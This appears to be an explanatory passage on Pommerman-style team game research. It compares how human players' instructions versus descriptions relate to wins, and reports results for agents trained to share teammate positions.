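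The researchers ended a game as soon as either person died. They counted it as a win if both enemies were dead, a loss if both were alive, and a tie if one was dead or if all four players died at once. The human teams won 15 games, tied 17 and lost 48, so in most games at least one person died before the team could win. The results don't show how many people were killed by their own bomb or their teammate's. The researchers also left out games that ended too early, which may have removed some of the quickest accidents.

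Players usually began by agreeing on which enemy to attack and telling each other where they were. In games they won, they more often told each other what to do, especially near the end. In ties, they more often described what they saw or were doing, and left the teammate to work out how to respond. The researchers concluded that direct instructions were more effective. It is uncertain whether the instructions helped teams win, since a team that has cornered an enemy also has more reason to give instructions.

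The written analysis focuses on attacks and doesn't compare how often people warned each other about bombs. But whether players describe or instruct could also affect safety. A player who says "I'm putting a bomb here" warns a teammate of the danger, while one who says "go left, I'll go up" also keeps them both from choosing the same way out. *Pow-Wow* describes people and programs trapping another player in the path of a blast by repeatedly trying to enter the same cell, which makes both players bounce back. Two teammates running for the same exit could do this to each other by accident.

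Players could have such detailed conversations because the game paused for them. A typical game lasted 15 to 20 minutes, although none went beyond 200 steps. At the competition's pace, a bomb explodes one second after a player lays it, which leaves no time to type a warning.

Programs can share information much faster than people can. The researchers trained agents that automatically received their teammate's position, along with the position of a chosen enemy whenever the teammate could see that enemy. They compared these agents with agents that had no such link by having each kind play 50 games against the standard rule-based agents.

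| Agents | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shared positions | 8 | 38 | 4 |
| With shared positions | 21 | 22 | 7 |

Sharing positions greatly increased the number of wins, which the researchers credit to agents attacking the same enemy together. The difference in losses is small enough to be due to chance. An agent also needs to know where its teammate is to avoid bombing it, but attacking together brings the two agents closer to each other's bombs. A count of teammate deaths would show which effect was stronger, but the published results include only wins, ties and losses.
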